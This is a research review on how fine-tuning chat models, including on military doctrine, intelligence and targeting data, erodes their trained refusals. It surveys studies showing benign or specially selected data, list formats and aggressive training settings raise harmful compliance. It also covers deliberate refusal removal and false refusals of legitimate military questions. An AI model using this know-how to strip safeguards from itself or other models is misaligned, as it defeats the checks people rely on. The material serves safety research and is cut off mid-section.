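# How fine-tuning on defense data affects the refusals of general language models

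## How chat models learn to refuse and how militaries customize them

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Armed forces fine-tune general models on data such as doctrine (the official manuals on how a force operates), intelligence reports and targeting records to teach them military vocabulary and procedures. Many of these models start as aligned chat models, which their developers trained to follow instructions but decline harmful requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. Since 2023 researchers have found that later training can weaken those refusals even when the new data contain no harmful requests or answers. Training on such harmless data is called benign fine-tuning, and an unintended drop in refusals after later training is called refusal erosion. Military use is a more complicated case because much of what a civilian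 chatbot declines to discuss is part of a soldier's ordinary work.

### From text prediction to refusal

Every chat model begins as a predictor of text. During pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next in a huge collection of documents. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the collection for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), contained trillions of tokens. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks, because predicting the next word of a web page is a different goal from following an instruction.

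Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, closed much of that gap with a three-step method, and most later chat models use some version of it. First, contractors wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers on about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked alternative outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The last step was reinforcement learning. The model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-weight GPT-3.

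Refusal training adds examples that pair a harmful request with an answer declining it. These examples may need to make up only a small share of the training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which a share of about 5% was often enough to produce safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the two typical parts of a refusal, the statement that declines and the rationale for declining. OpenAI taught gpt-oss to refuse through deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a written content policy before it answers.

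Models learn more from these examples than the rule the developer intended. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) edited only the harmful part out of harmful training requests, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. They then took a version of Llama 3 that no longer refused much and trained it to refuse the original requests. The share of harmless rewrites it refused rose from 3.63% to 100%. When the researchers mixed in ordinary helpful examples and gave them four-fifths of the weight in training, the model still refused 71.37% of the rewrites.

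Those are false refusals, meaning refusals of requests that are legitimate for that user and setting. The rates come from a small model and a narrow set of refusals, so they are weak evidence of how often a commercial model errs. The mechanism is more useful than the rates. Harmless wording that often appears in harmful requests becomes what Xue and colleagues call a refusal trigger, and military questions are full of such wording. For example, a question about how to recognize a roadside bomb shares most of its words with a question about how to make one.

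Training a model either to comply fully or to refuse can also make its response depend on small changes in wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show OpenAI's o3 model fully answering a technical question about igniting pyrotechnic material, then refusing a request for the same information in slightly more suspicious words. For GPT-5, they instead scored each answer in training for safety, *s*, and helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1, and rewarded the product *h* × *s*. A clearly unsafe answer therefore receives no reward however helpful it is, while a cautious general answer can score higher than a bare refusal. A soldier who needs the specifics still does not get them. On a military test, such an answer could well count as a deflection, which neither refuses outright nor gives the help requested. Counting only flat refusals would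 therefore miss part of the effect of safety training.

### What fine-tuning optimizes

A fine-tuning record usually consists of a standing instruction (the system prompt), a user's message, and the answer that the model should give. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective as follows:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta\right)$$

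There are *m* records. In record *i*, *s* is the system prompt, *u* is the user's message and *a* is the target answer. The starting model's weights are θ, and training changes them by Δθ. The goal of training is to find the Δθ that makes the target answers most probable, given the prompts.

The model produces an answer one token at a time, so the log-probability of the whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The answer then has a probability of 0.36, and the record adds 1.02, the negative natural log of 0.36, to the training loss. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95, the record adds only 0.21.

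Refusal training can use this same objective, with refusals as the target answers. Doctrine training uses it with doctrine. The sum has one term for each record in the customer's data and none for any request outside them, so if those data contain no harmful requests, nothing in the objective holds the old refusals in place. They survive only if the new weights happen not to disturb them. (A customer can add refusal examples to the mix, but has to decide to.)

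A few settings control how far training moves the weights. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. The batch size is the number of records used for each adjustment, and a large batch averages out the oddities of single records. An epoch is one full pass through the data. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) tuned gpt-oss-20b on military documents. They got their best results with a learning rate of one millionth or lower, batches of more than 1,000 records, and five to ten epochs. Small batches disturbed the model's reasoning.

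Full fine-tuning may change every weight. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices, whose product is added to a large weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has about 16.8 million entries, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. This lowers the cost of fine-tuning, but LoRA can still weaken refusals because the added numbers alter the output just as changed weights would.

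The chat template is the set of fixed markers around a user's message that indicate who is speaking and when the model should start its answer. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with its own template, harmony, which also separates the model's reasoning from the answer the user sees. Customers sometimes use a different template. The EdgeRunner team got slightly better results when it trained with a simpler one and then ran the model with harmony.

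### Four ways to customize a model

The lightest way to customize a model is to write instructions into the prompt, such as telling it to answer as a logistics planner and use a given report format. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil, which joined the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform in August 2026, includes custom GPTs. In the commercial product, a custom GPT is a saved set of instructions, often with reference files. Instructions may well alter what the model declines in that conversation, but they do not change its weights, so deleting them restores the earlier behavior.

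Document retrieval also leaves the model's weights unchanged. Software searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. The Pentagon has treated this as quite different from training. In March 2026 The Decoder reported that commercial models had so far been allowed to read classified data but not be trained on it, and that officials were discussing secure sites where AI companies could train military versions on such data.

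Fine-tuning by the customer changes the model's weights, or adds new ones in the case of LoRA. A customer can train an open-weight model on its own machines, or upload records to a vendor that trains and hosts the model without handing over the weights. Whether fine-tuning can erode refusals depends on the starting model. EdgeRunner 20B began as an aligned chat model. For the third version of the US Army's TRACLM, Ruiz and Sell (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, started with a pretrained model that had no chat training and trained it on about 500,000 doctrine questions and answers plus 300,000 general ones. That starting model had no trained refusals to erode.

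A vendor can change refusals more thoroughly in a special version of its model than a customer can by fine-tuning. The vendor holds the original training data and can redo refusal training under another policy, while a customer can only add a training stage at the end. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say this wording is not in the signed contract. A special version normally has different weights, but its name doesn't prove that. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) calls the models on GenAI.mil "government-tuned", which could mean retrained weights, a different system prompt, or looser filters.

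### What defense training records look like

Military documents seldom come as questions and answers, so the trainer has to convert them. For EdgeRunner 20B, one language model summarized each document, a second wrote question-and-answer pairs from the document's sections, using the summary as context, and a third accepted, repaired or discarded each pair. The process yielded 1.6 million records. The three records below were invented for illustration.

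| Kind of data (illustration) | Prompt | Target answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctrine question and answer | What should a patrol leader cover in the briefing before the patrol leaves camp? | The route, the timings, each person's task, the signals, and what to do if someone gets lost. |
| Intelligence report with its summary | Summarize in one sentence: "On 2 May observers at Post Birch counted 5 trucks heading north before 0900. On 3 May they counted 14. Fog hid the road after 0900 on both days." | Northbound morning truck traffic at Post Birch rose from 5 on 2 May to 14 on 3 May, with no counts after 0900 because of fog. |
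| Targeting record turned into a structured form | Turn this note into fields: "Exercise only. Building 12 on the practice range is an empty storehouse. A clinic stands 300 m to the east. Last check 1 May. No legal review yet." | Exercise: yes. Object: Building 12. Type: storehouse. Occupied: no. Protected site nearby: clinic, 300 m east. Last check: 1 May. Legal review: not done. |

All three train the model to answer directly, and none contains a refusal. Thousands of summaries or filled-in forms would make task-style data, which consists of many examples of one narrow task. A broad set of doctrine questions looks more like instruction-style data, which pairs varied requests with direct, helpful answers, as the public Alpaca and Dolly datasets do. Some real targeting records concern strikes on people, and whether training on them still counts as benign depends on whether one regards a lawful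 strike as a harm that the model should decline to assist.

### Obstacle or safeguard

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, argue that a model "must not refuse to answer" a soldier's legitimate question. They reason that military action is inherently violent and that soldiers have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them, often with little time. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the problem they describe is real enough. Their argument depends heavily on the question being legitimate, and a model usually cannot verify from text who is typing or under what orders.

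Others regard refusals as protection. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when the outlet asked it to help prioritize drone strike targets. In a headquarters, such a refusal could force staff to recheck an order that is unlawful or based on a mistake, such as an old database entry that lists a clinic as a storehouse.

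This gives more protection the more closely refusals follow the law, but the training described above gives little reason to expect a close match. Refusals depend on a request's wording and the company's content policy, so a model may answer an unlawful request in dry technical language and refuse a lawful one in blunt language. Khlaaf also objects to private companies setting the guardrails for a state's use of force, so holding the protective view does not mean defending whatever refusals a commercial model has.

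Both sides need to know whether a refusal was lost by accident or removed on purpose. Refusal erosion is the accidental kind. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its earlier safety training, or that pressure to be helpful may work against that training, and they worry that such losses are easy to overlook. In deliberate removal, developers choose to reduce refusals, as FitzGerald and colleagues did by editing a military model's weights. The resulting models can be similar, but a team that removes refusals on purpose has a reason to measure the change, while a team that only wanted better answers about doctrine may never check for one.

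Some apparent refusals come from a runtime guardrail, a filter outside the model's weights that blocks requests or answers. Fine-tuning the model does not change this filter, and an administrator can switch it off without any training. OpenAI warns that developers who use gpt-oss may have to build extra safeguards to match the protections around its hosted products, since a download includes only the weights. FitzGerald and colleagues attribute the blank responses in their tests to guardrails and classify them separately from refusals, because guardrails are much easier to change or remove than the model's own behavior. Without that separation, a tester who compares a vendor's hosted model with a fine-tuned copy on a military laptop could attribute a drop in refusals to the training data when the cause is the missing filter.

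## Fine-tuning experiments with everyday training data

Most of the evidence that harmless data can weaken refusals comes from before-and-after experiments. Researchers send an aligned chat model a fixed list of harmful requests and measure its harmful compliance, which is the share of those requests it helps with. They then fine-tune the model on harmless data and send the same requests again.

### The first results

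Qi and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in 2023 on Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned all of Llama's parameters with Meta's recommended settings. They could fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's service, where the only setting they controlled was the number of epochs. They tested the models on 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, based on the policy, the request and a scoring guide. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, so it is a strict measure of harmful compliance.

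One pass over Alpaca raised the harmfulness rate on the 330 requests from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly raised it somewhat less, from 4.5% to 23.9% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% in Llama. LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset of questions and answers about images, raised Llama's rate from 0% to 18.8%. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the researchers used both before and after training. The increase also varied by category of request, and mixing refusal examples into the Alpaca data offset only part of it.

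People often confuse these figures with another result in the same paper, where training on 10 to 100 examples that were openly harmful, or that taught the model to obey every instruction, raised harmfulness rates to as high as 91.8%. The benign runs used whole datasets, about 15,000 records for Dolly and 50,000 for Alpaca, and more than two-thirds of the answers afterwards still fell short of the top harm score. These runs provide no evidence that ten ordinary records can remove a model's refusals.

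### Which harmless examples do the most damage

A small part of a harmless dataset could still account for most of the damage. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for that part by asking how training on one example affects the model's loss on another. Suppose a single training step on a harmless example *z* changes the weights from θ to θ′. Let *z*′ be a harmful request paired with an answer that complies. The loss on *z*′ then falls by approximately

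$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta')\ \approx\ \eta\,\langle \nabla \ell(z';\theta),\ \nabla \ell(z;\theta)\rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate, and each gradient ∇ℓ is the direction of weight change that raises the loss on that example fastest. If the two gradients point partly the same way, their inner product is positive, and the step on the harmless example also makes the harmful answer more probable. This can happen even if the harmless example mentions nothing dangerous.

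Luxi He and her co-authors ranked the records in Alpaca and Dolly by how closely their gradients matched those of a few harmful examples and differed from those of refusals. A second ranking used the similarity of the model's internal states. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on the top 100 records, tested it on 520 harmful requests, and used GPT-3.5 to judge the responses.

In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for outliers without using the harmful examples. When *z* and *z*′ are the same example, the inner product above is the squared length of that example's gradient, which measures how strongly training on it changes the weights. They adjusted this measure for answer length, trained the same model on the top 100 records, and tested it on the 330 requests from Qi and colleagues. They reported average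 harm scores from 1 to 5, so only the pattern can be compared with the percentages.

| Training data for Llama-2-7b-Chat | Harmful compliance, He and colleagues | Average harm score, Guan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 1.18 |
| 100 random records | Alpaca 13.0%, Dolly 8.2% | Alpaca 1.13, Dolly 1.21 |
| 100 selected records | Alpaca 71.0%, Dolly 53.3% (better of two rankings) | Alpaca 3.47, Dolly 3.71 |
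| Whole dataset | Alpaca 34.6%, Dolly 44.8% | Alpaca 1.38, Dolly 1.61 |

The claim that a few hundred harmless examples can undo a model's safety training rests on the third row, where researchers had searched tens of thousands of records for those most damaging to safety. Training on 100 random records weakened safety far less, and in the second experiment hardly at all. Random samples are not always safe, though. After training on 100 random Alpaca records, Llama-3-8B complied with 25.9% of the requests and Gemma-7B with 34.2%. The comparison with whole datasets is also imperfect, because He and colleagues trained on the small sets for five passes in small batches and on the full sets for one pass in large batches.

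Adding other training data does not make the damaging records safe. When Guan and colleagues mixed about 20 selected records (1%) into 2,000 from Dolly, the model became clearly more harmful than after training on 2,000 random ones. In another test, they trained the model on the selected records and then on 2,000 clinical questions and answers, and much of the damage remained.

Many of the records that He and colleagues selected were lists or math problems, so they tested these formats directly. Training on 100 Alpaca records that asked for lists led to 39.4% harmful compliance, and training on 100 math records led to 56.3%. They also rewrote the answers in 100 random records as lists, which raised harmful compliance after training from 13.0% to 55.5%. This comparison is the most informative of the three because only the form of the answers changed.

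A likely reason is how answers begin. A refusal tends to begin with something like "I'm sorry", while a list begins with "1.", and a model that has started a list tends to finish it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews proposed explanations, including the view that refusal training mostly affects the first tokens of the output. The short-answer results of Guan and colleagues fit this view. Before they adjusted for length, over 90% of their outliers had extremely short answers, and training on answers of under four tokens severely damaged refusals. The resulting models also replied in a word or two, which limits the practical harm. Military manuals contain many numbered steps and checklists, so the list result probably matters more for fine-tuning on doctrine than the topics in Alpaca do.

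The harm from fine-tuning also depends on how new the answers are to the model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, had Llama-3.2-1B answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained it on its own answers. The resulting models were much less harmful than those trained on the original answers, and one pass over the self-answered Dolly set even made the model safer than before fine-tuning. The software, the LoRA method and the questions were the same, so the damage must come largely from the answers. A model already gives its own answers a fairly high probability, so training on them changes the model less.

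Evidence is contradictory on another property, the data's similarity to the data used in the original safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that Hsiung and colleagues found such similarity can override safety training. But *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) found the least damage from ORCA, another collection of instructions and answers, which was the dataset most similar to a public set of safety examples. After training on 50,000 ORCA records, Llama-2-7b-Chat answered 0.19% of harmful requests, compared with 18.5% after training on Alpaca. However, the similarity scores were all close to zero (0.013 for ORCA and 0.005 for Alpaca), and the public safety set may differ from the data Meta used for safety training. Kim and colleagues doubt that similarity explains the gap.

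Military data may also contain legitimate questions that the starting model refuses, which Alpaca and Dolly mostly lack. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) rewords harmless requests until an aligned model tends to refuse them, pairs them with the ordinary helpful answers, and examines when learning from these pairs leads a model to answer harmful requests too. A doctrine dataset with questions about ambushes or explosives would include many such pairs without anyone planning it.

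### Learning rate and batch size

The same data can do more or less damage depending on the training settings. Qi and colleagues repeated the Alpaca run on Llama with a learning rate of 0.00005 instead of 0.00002, and with batches of 16, 32 and 64 records instead of 128. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers, but more epochs did not reliably do so.

At the higher learning rate, the same gradient moves the weights 2.5 times as far. The random part of a batch's average gradient shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so the gradient from a batch of 16 is about 2.8 times as noisy as one from a batch of 128. The smaller batch also requires eight times as many steps per pass, about 3,100 for Alpaca instead of 390. Comparing batch sizes over one pass therefore changes both the noise and the number of steps, and either could be responsible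 for the damage.

Kim and colleagues tested the settings more thoroughly, varying the learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation, and gave the slower runs extra epochs to catch up. Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients of several small batches before changing the weights, which gives a small machine the effect of a large batch. The best settings cut the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7b-Chat answered after training on Dolly from 16.0% to 4.6%, without lowering its score for general helpfulness. They conclude that poor settings often cause the damage and that safety problems "can largely be avoided" without special safety data.

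Their own results support a weaker conclusion. Under the best settings, harmful compliance was still 13.3% in Qwen2.5-3B and 18.3% in Phi-3, down from 63.5% and 49.0% under the default settings. On requests that disguise their harmful purpose, the well-tuned Llama still gave harmful answers 48.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% under the default settings. Its score on complex harmless requests was also lower, at 74.8% instead of 80.5%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model refusing more requests of every kind, which would make it less useful to a soldier with legitimate questions.

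Kim and colleagues explain the effect of settings with the idea of a safety basin, a region around the original weights within which refusals survive. When they added random noise to a model's weights, without using any training data, refusals disappeared at a noise level where general performance was declining only slowly. Refusals therefore seem more fragile than most of the model's abilities, and may be damaged by moving the weights far enough in almost any direction. In the fine-tuned models, too, harmful compliance tended to be higher the further the weights had moved. After training on Dolly, the harmful compliance rate was 16.0% with full fine-tuning at default settings and 3.7% with LoRA, which limits how far the weights move. Keeping a running average of the weights during training, which prevents sudden shifts, reduced the rate to between 2% and 3%.

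By these standards, the EdgeRunner team's preferred settings for its military model look gentle. The learning rate was at least 20 times lower than Qi and colleagues', and the batches were at least about eight times larger. But the team also trained for much longer. Five to ten passes over 1.6 million records, in batches of 1,000, take 8,000 to 16,000 steps. The optimizers common in fine-tuning move each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far a weight can move. That limit is about 0.008 for the Alpaca run and 0.008 to 0.016 for a military run at a learning rate of one millionth. The low learning rate alone therefore does not guarantee that the weights stayed close to their starting values, although less of the movement is random with large batches.

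### How much the scores vary

All these percentages depend on seemingly trivial details, and Fraser and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada measured how much. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on equal amounts of Dolly and Alpaca, saved each model after every epoch, and repeated each run with five random seeds. A seed fixes the random parts of training, such as the order of the records. Including the runs on self-written answers, this gave 150 saved models, which they tested on 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark.

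Training on the original answers made both models substantially more harmful in every case, so the direction of the effect was stable. Its size was less so. In the most extreme case, four epochs on Dolly left Llama complying with 73% or 82% of the requests depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. (The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to the versions without chat training. If those are the ones it tested, they had little refusal training to lose, which would affect the size of the rises more than the spread between seeds.)

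Scores varied even when the researchers tested one saved model repeatedly. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of 0.7, the same model scolded a user for a racist request in one test and fulfilled it in another. The fine-tuned models varied more between tests than the originals did. Larger models show the seed effect too. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* that harmful compliance differed between seeds by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26.

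Chance can affect any single before-and-after figure. Qi and colleagues measured 16.1% for Llama after fine-tuning on Alpaca, using 330 requests. The choice of requests alone gives that figure a margin of about 4 points either way, and a new training run could shift it further. The rise from 0.3% to 16.1% is too large to put down to chance. The difference between 16.1% for Alpaca and 12.1% for Dolly is not, so it doesn't show that Alpaca is the more dangerous dataset.

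Other laboratories' results confirm this. After training the same Llama model on all of Alpaca, Kim and colleagues scored 18.5% of its answers as harmful, and He and colleagues 34.6%. The four studies that trained this model on the full Alpaca and Dolly datasets disagree about which does more damage. Alpaca was worse in Qi's and Kim's studies, and Dolly in He's and Guan's. Part of the spread comes from differences in scoring. Kim and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, which can include useless or evasive answers. On one set of answers, He and colleagues got 94.6% with this method and 71.0% with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

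The number of training runs needed depends on the question. An army about to deploy a particular model can test that model several times and ignore what other seeds would have produced, at least until it retrains. Measuring how doctrine data affect refusals in general requires several training runs. A five-point change after a single run on military manuals would be weak evidence of any effect.

### How far the results carry over

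Within their limits, these experiments are strong evidence that fine-tuning caused the extra harmful answers. Qi and colleagues used the same requests and system prompts before and after training and set the temperature to 0 to reduce randomness, so only the fine-tuning differed. The comparison between random and selected records is also strong evidence that the choice of data affected the number of harmful answers, because both sets had 100 records and the same training settings.

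Predictions for other data and other models have been much less reliable, for example with math problems. He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, and its harmful compliance rose from 0% to 41.0%. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also reports more harmful answers from Llama-2 and Mistral models after training on GSM8K. But Cao and colleagues found the same dataset mostly harmless in newer models trained with LoRA. The models and the training recipe both changed between these studies, so it is hard to tell which explains the different results.

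Vendor-hosted models are even harder to predict. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Dolly and Alpaca through OpenAI's service, it complied with fewer harmful requests, the opposite of what happened to GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. However, some of its remaining harmful answers were more abusive than anything the original model had produced. OpenAI's log listed a check against its usage policies before the new model became available, and the researchers suspect that the company had added safety measures during training or use. Results from such a service may therefore not hold for an open-weight model trained on the same data.

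## A study of 138 fine-tuned models: which data weaken refusal and what changes inside

Studies that use different models and training settings are hard to compare, as the conflicting findings on math problems show. In November 2026 Cao and colleagues reduced this problem by fine-tuning eight chat models with the same recipe on the same harmless datasets. They also examined the fine-tuned models' internals, because refusal rates alone can't show whether a model that refuses less has stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or still distinguishes them and answers anyway.

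### Eight models and one recipe

Seven of the eight models use all their weights for every token: Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B, Gemma-3-12B, OLMo-2-13B and three sizes of Qwen3. The eighth, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Three of the five datasets are instruction-style: Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, which contains programming requests. The other two, GSM8K's math problems and MedQA's medical exam questions, are task-style.

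Each LoRA run trained the model on 1,600 examples, in 200 steps of eight. LoRA added rank-16 weights only to the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Using three random seeds for each pairing of model and dataset produced 120 fine-tuned models. Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on the instruction-style datasets produced another 18.

Cao and colleagues then sent every model 288 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. Two language models from different companies labeled each answer as a refusal, a deflection, compliance or incoherent text. Their labels for whether an answer complied matched in 98.7% of cases after LoRA and 93.3% after full fine-tuning, but no person checked the labels. Partial help counted as compliance, even with a disclaimer, so the compliance rates use a looser standard than those in Qi's 2023 experiments, which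 counted only answers with the highest harm score.

The table gives harmful compliance in percent, averaged over the three seeds.

| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 47 | 45 | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 26 | 28 | 28 | 3 | 3 |
| Ministral-8B | 24 | 66 | 50 | 83 | 24 | 24 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7 | 21 | 14 | 14 | 5 | 3 |
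| OLMo-2-13B | 1 | 23 | 38 | 9 | 28 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 17 | 19 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 19 | 15 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 1 | 79 | 69 | 79 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning | 3 | 47 | 47 | 62 | – | – |

The researchers count a run as weakening refusal if it raised harmful compliance by at least 10 percentage points, and 84 of the 138 runs did. Among the seven main models, instruction-style data weakened refusal in 54 of 63 LoRA runs: all 21 on Alpaca, 18 on Dolly and 15 on Code-Alpaca. The other nine still raised compliance by 2 to 10 points. Code-Alpaca contains only programming help, yet one Ministral model trained on it complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

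Full fine-tuning weakened refusal in all 18 runs, and by much more than LoRA did on the same data. Refusal weakened less in the larger Qwen3 models than in the smallest, but size may not be the reason, because Qwen's developers trained the 32B model differently from the 8B and 14B models.

Some averages hide large differences between seeds. After training on Code-Alpaca, the three Qwen3-14B models complied with 10.1%, 13.2% and 35.8% of the requests. In 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset trained with LoRA, some seeds crossed the 10-point line and others did not.

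### Instruction-style and task-style data

Fine-tuning on GSM8K or MedQA left refusals almost unchanged in every model except OLMo-2, whose harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points in all three GSM8K runs. Cao and colleagues do not explain the increase.

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar contrast in *Do as I do (Safely)*. They call data task-specific if it has correct answers for scoring a model. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass on each of seven such datasets, ranging from true-or-false questions to GSM8K, in the format people normally use. Compliance with one set of harmful instructions stayed at 0% for all seven datasets. Compliance with a second set fell slightly, from 19% to between 14% and 18%.

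The researchers then had another language model rewrite the same records as varied commands with full-sentence answers. After training on rewritten records from PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, Llama complied with 64% of the harmful instructions. After training on the other rewritten datasets, it complied with between 2% (GSM8K) and 39%. The subject matter had not changed, so the form of the records probably accounts for much of the weakened refusal. However, an appendix describes training on a random 1% of the rewritten records, so the amount of data may have differed too. A team that turns field manuals into training records also has to choose what form the records take.

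One plausible reason is that a rigid format limits what the model learns. If every training prompt is a multiple-choice question, the model can learn to answer such questions without changing how it responds to ordinary requests. With varied requests, the simplest thing to learn is to answer whatever the user asks.

However, task-style data can also weaken refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on SAMSum, a dataset of conversations with short summaries, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it instead to turn questions into database queries raised the rate to 15.4%, while GSM8K raised it only to 3.3%. A Gemma model hardly changed on any of the three, but they trained it at a quarter of Llama's learning rate. The SAMSum result is relevant to defense data because summarizing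 reports is a common intelligence task.

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion that ordinary users are unlikely to produce harmful models with task data. After one pass over GSM8K, their Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 31% of harmful requests, averaged over three test sets. Mistral-7B reached 90%, but it had already given unsafe answers to 65.5% of the requests in one of those sets before this training. At a learning rate ten times lower, close to the one Eiras and colleagues used, task data weakened refusal much less, except in Mistral. The higher learning rate gave better results on most of the tasks, so a customer has a reason to choose it.

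Cao and colleagues used the same high learning rate and still found GSM8K mostly harmless. But they trained only the attention layers on 1,600 examples, whereas Zhang and colleagues added LoRA weights to every linear layer and used about 7,200 examples. The larger study's finding that task-style data does little harm may therefore hold only for short, light training. A military project with hundreds of thousands of records can't rely on that finding, even if every record has the same narrow format.

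### How many examples it takes

In the earlier Llama-2 experiments, 100 random records did far less damage than 100 that researchers had picked for their effect on safety. The newer studies suggest that ordinary, unselected records can weaken refusals quickly too.

Cao and colleagues tested 40 LoRA runs, one for each combination of model and dataset, at several points during training. Refusal had weakened by the end of training in 22 of them. In those 22, harmful compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 200 examples (25 steps of eight records), 18 after 400, 20 after 800 and 22 at the end. Most of the increase thus came from the first few hundred examples, although in the typical run the first 200 produced less than half of it. The final model in the typical run still refused or deflected most harmful requests.

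*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca records, repeated five times, raised its rate of harmful answers from 6.2% to 75.4%. The rate still reached 52.7% when the researchers chose the 100 records whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Under these settings, therefore, records don't have to be selected for looking harmful to raise the rate.

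The training settings were harsh enough to damage the model's general ability, however. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 55% after those 100 records and to 28% after 5,000, barely better than guessing among four options. Few customers would deploy such a model. With LoRA, the rate of harmful answers was 2.4% after the same 100 records. After 5,000 it was 44.8%, but the MMLU score fell by only about three points. The LoRA result is more worrying in practice because the usual tests of ability would show little sign of a problem.

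### Reading harmfulness from the model's internal states

To find out what had changed inside the models, Cao and colleagues used linear probes. As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The state at a given token also draws on the tokens before it, so the state at the end of a request can reflect the whole request. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the state *h* by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant:

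$$s(h) = w\cdot h + b$$

They fitted a separate probe for each layer and each of two token positions in the aligned model, before any fine-tuning. They set the weights *w* and the constant *b* using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, so that harmful requests scored high and harmless ones low. They then ran 288 new requests of each kind through every fine-tuned model and scored its hidden states with *w* and *b* frozen. This tests whether the information about harmfulness is still where it was in the aligned model. A newly fitted probe could find that information even if fine-tuning had moved it elsewhere in the hidden state.

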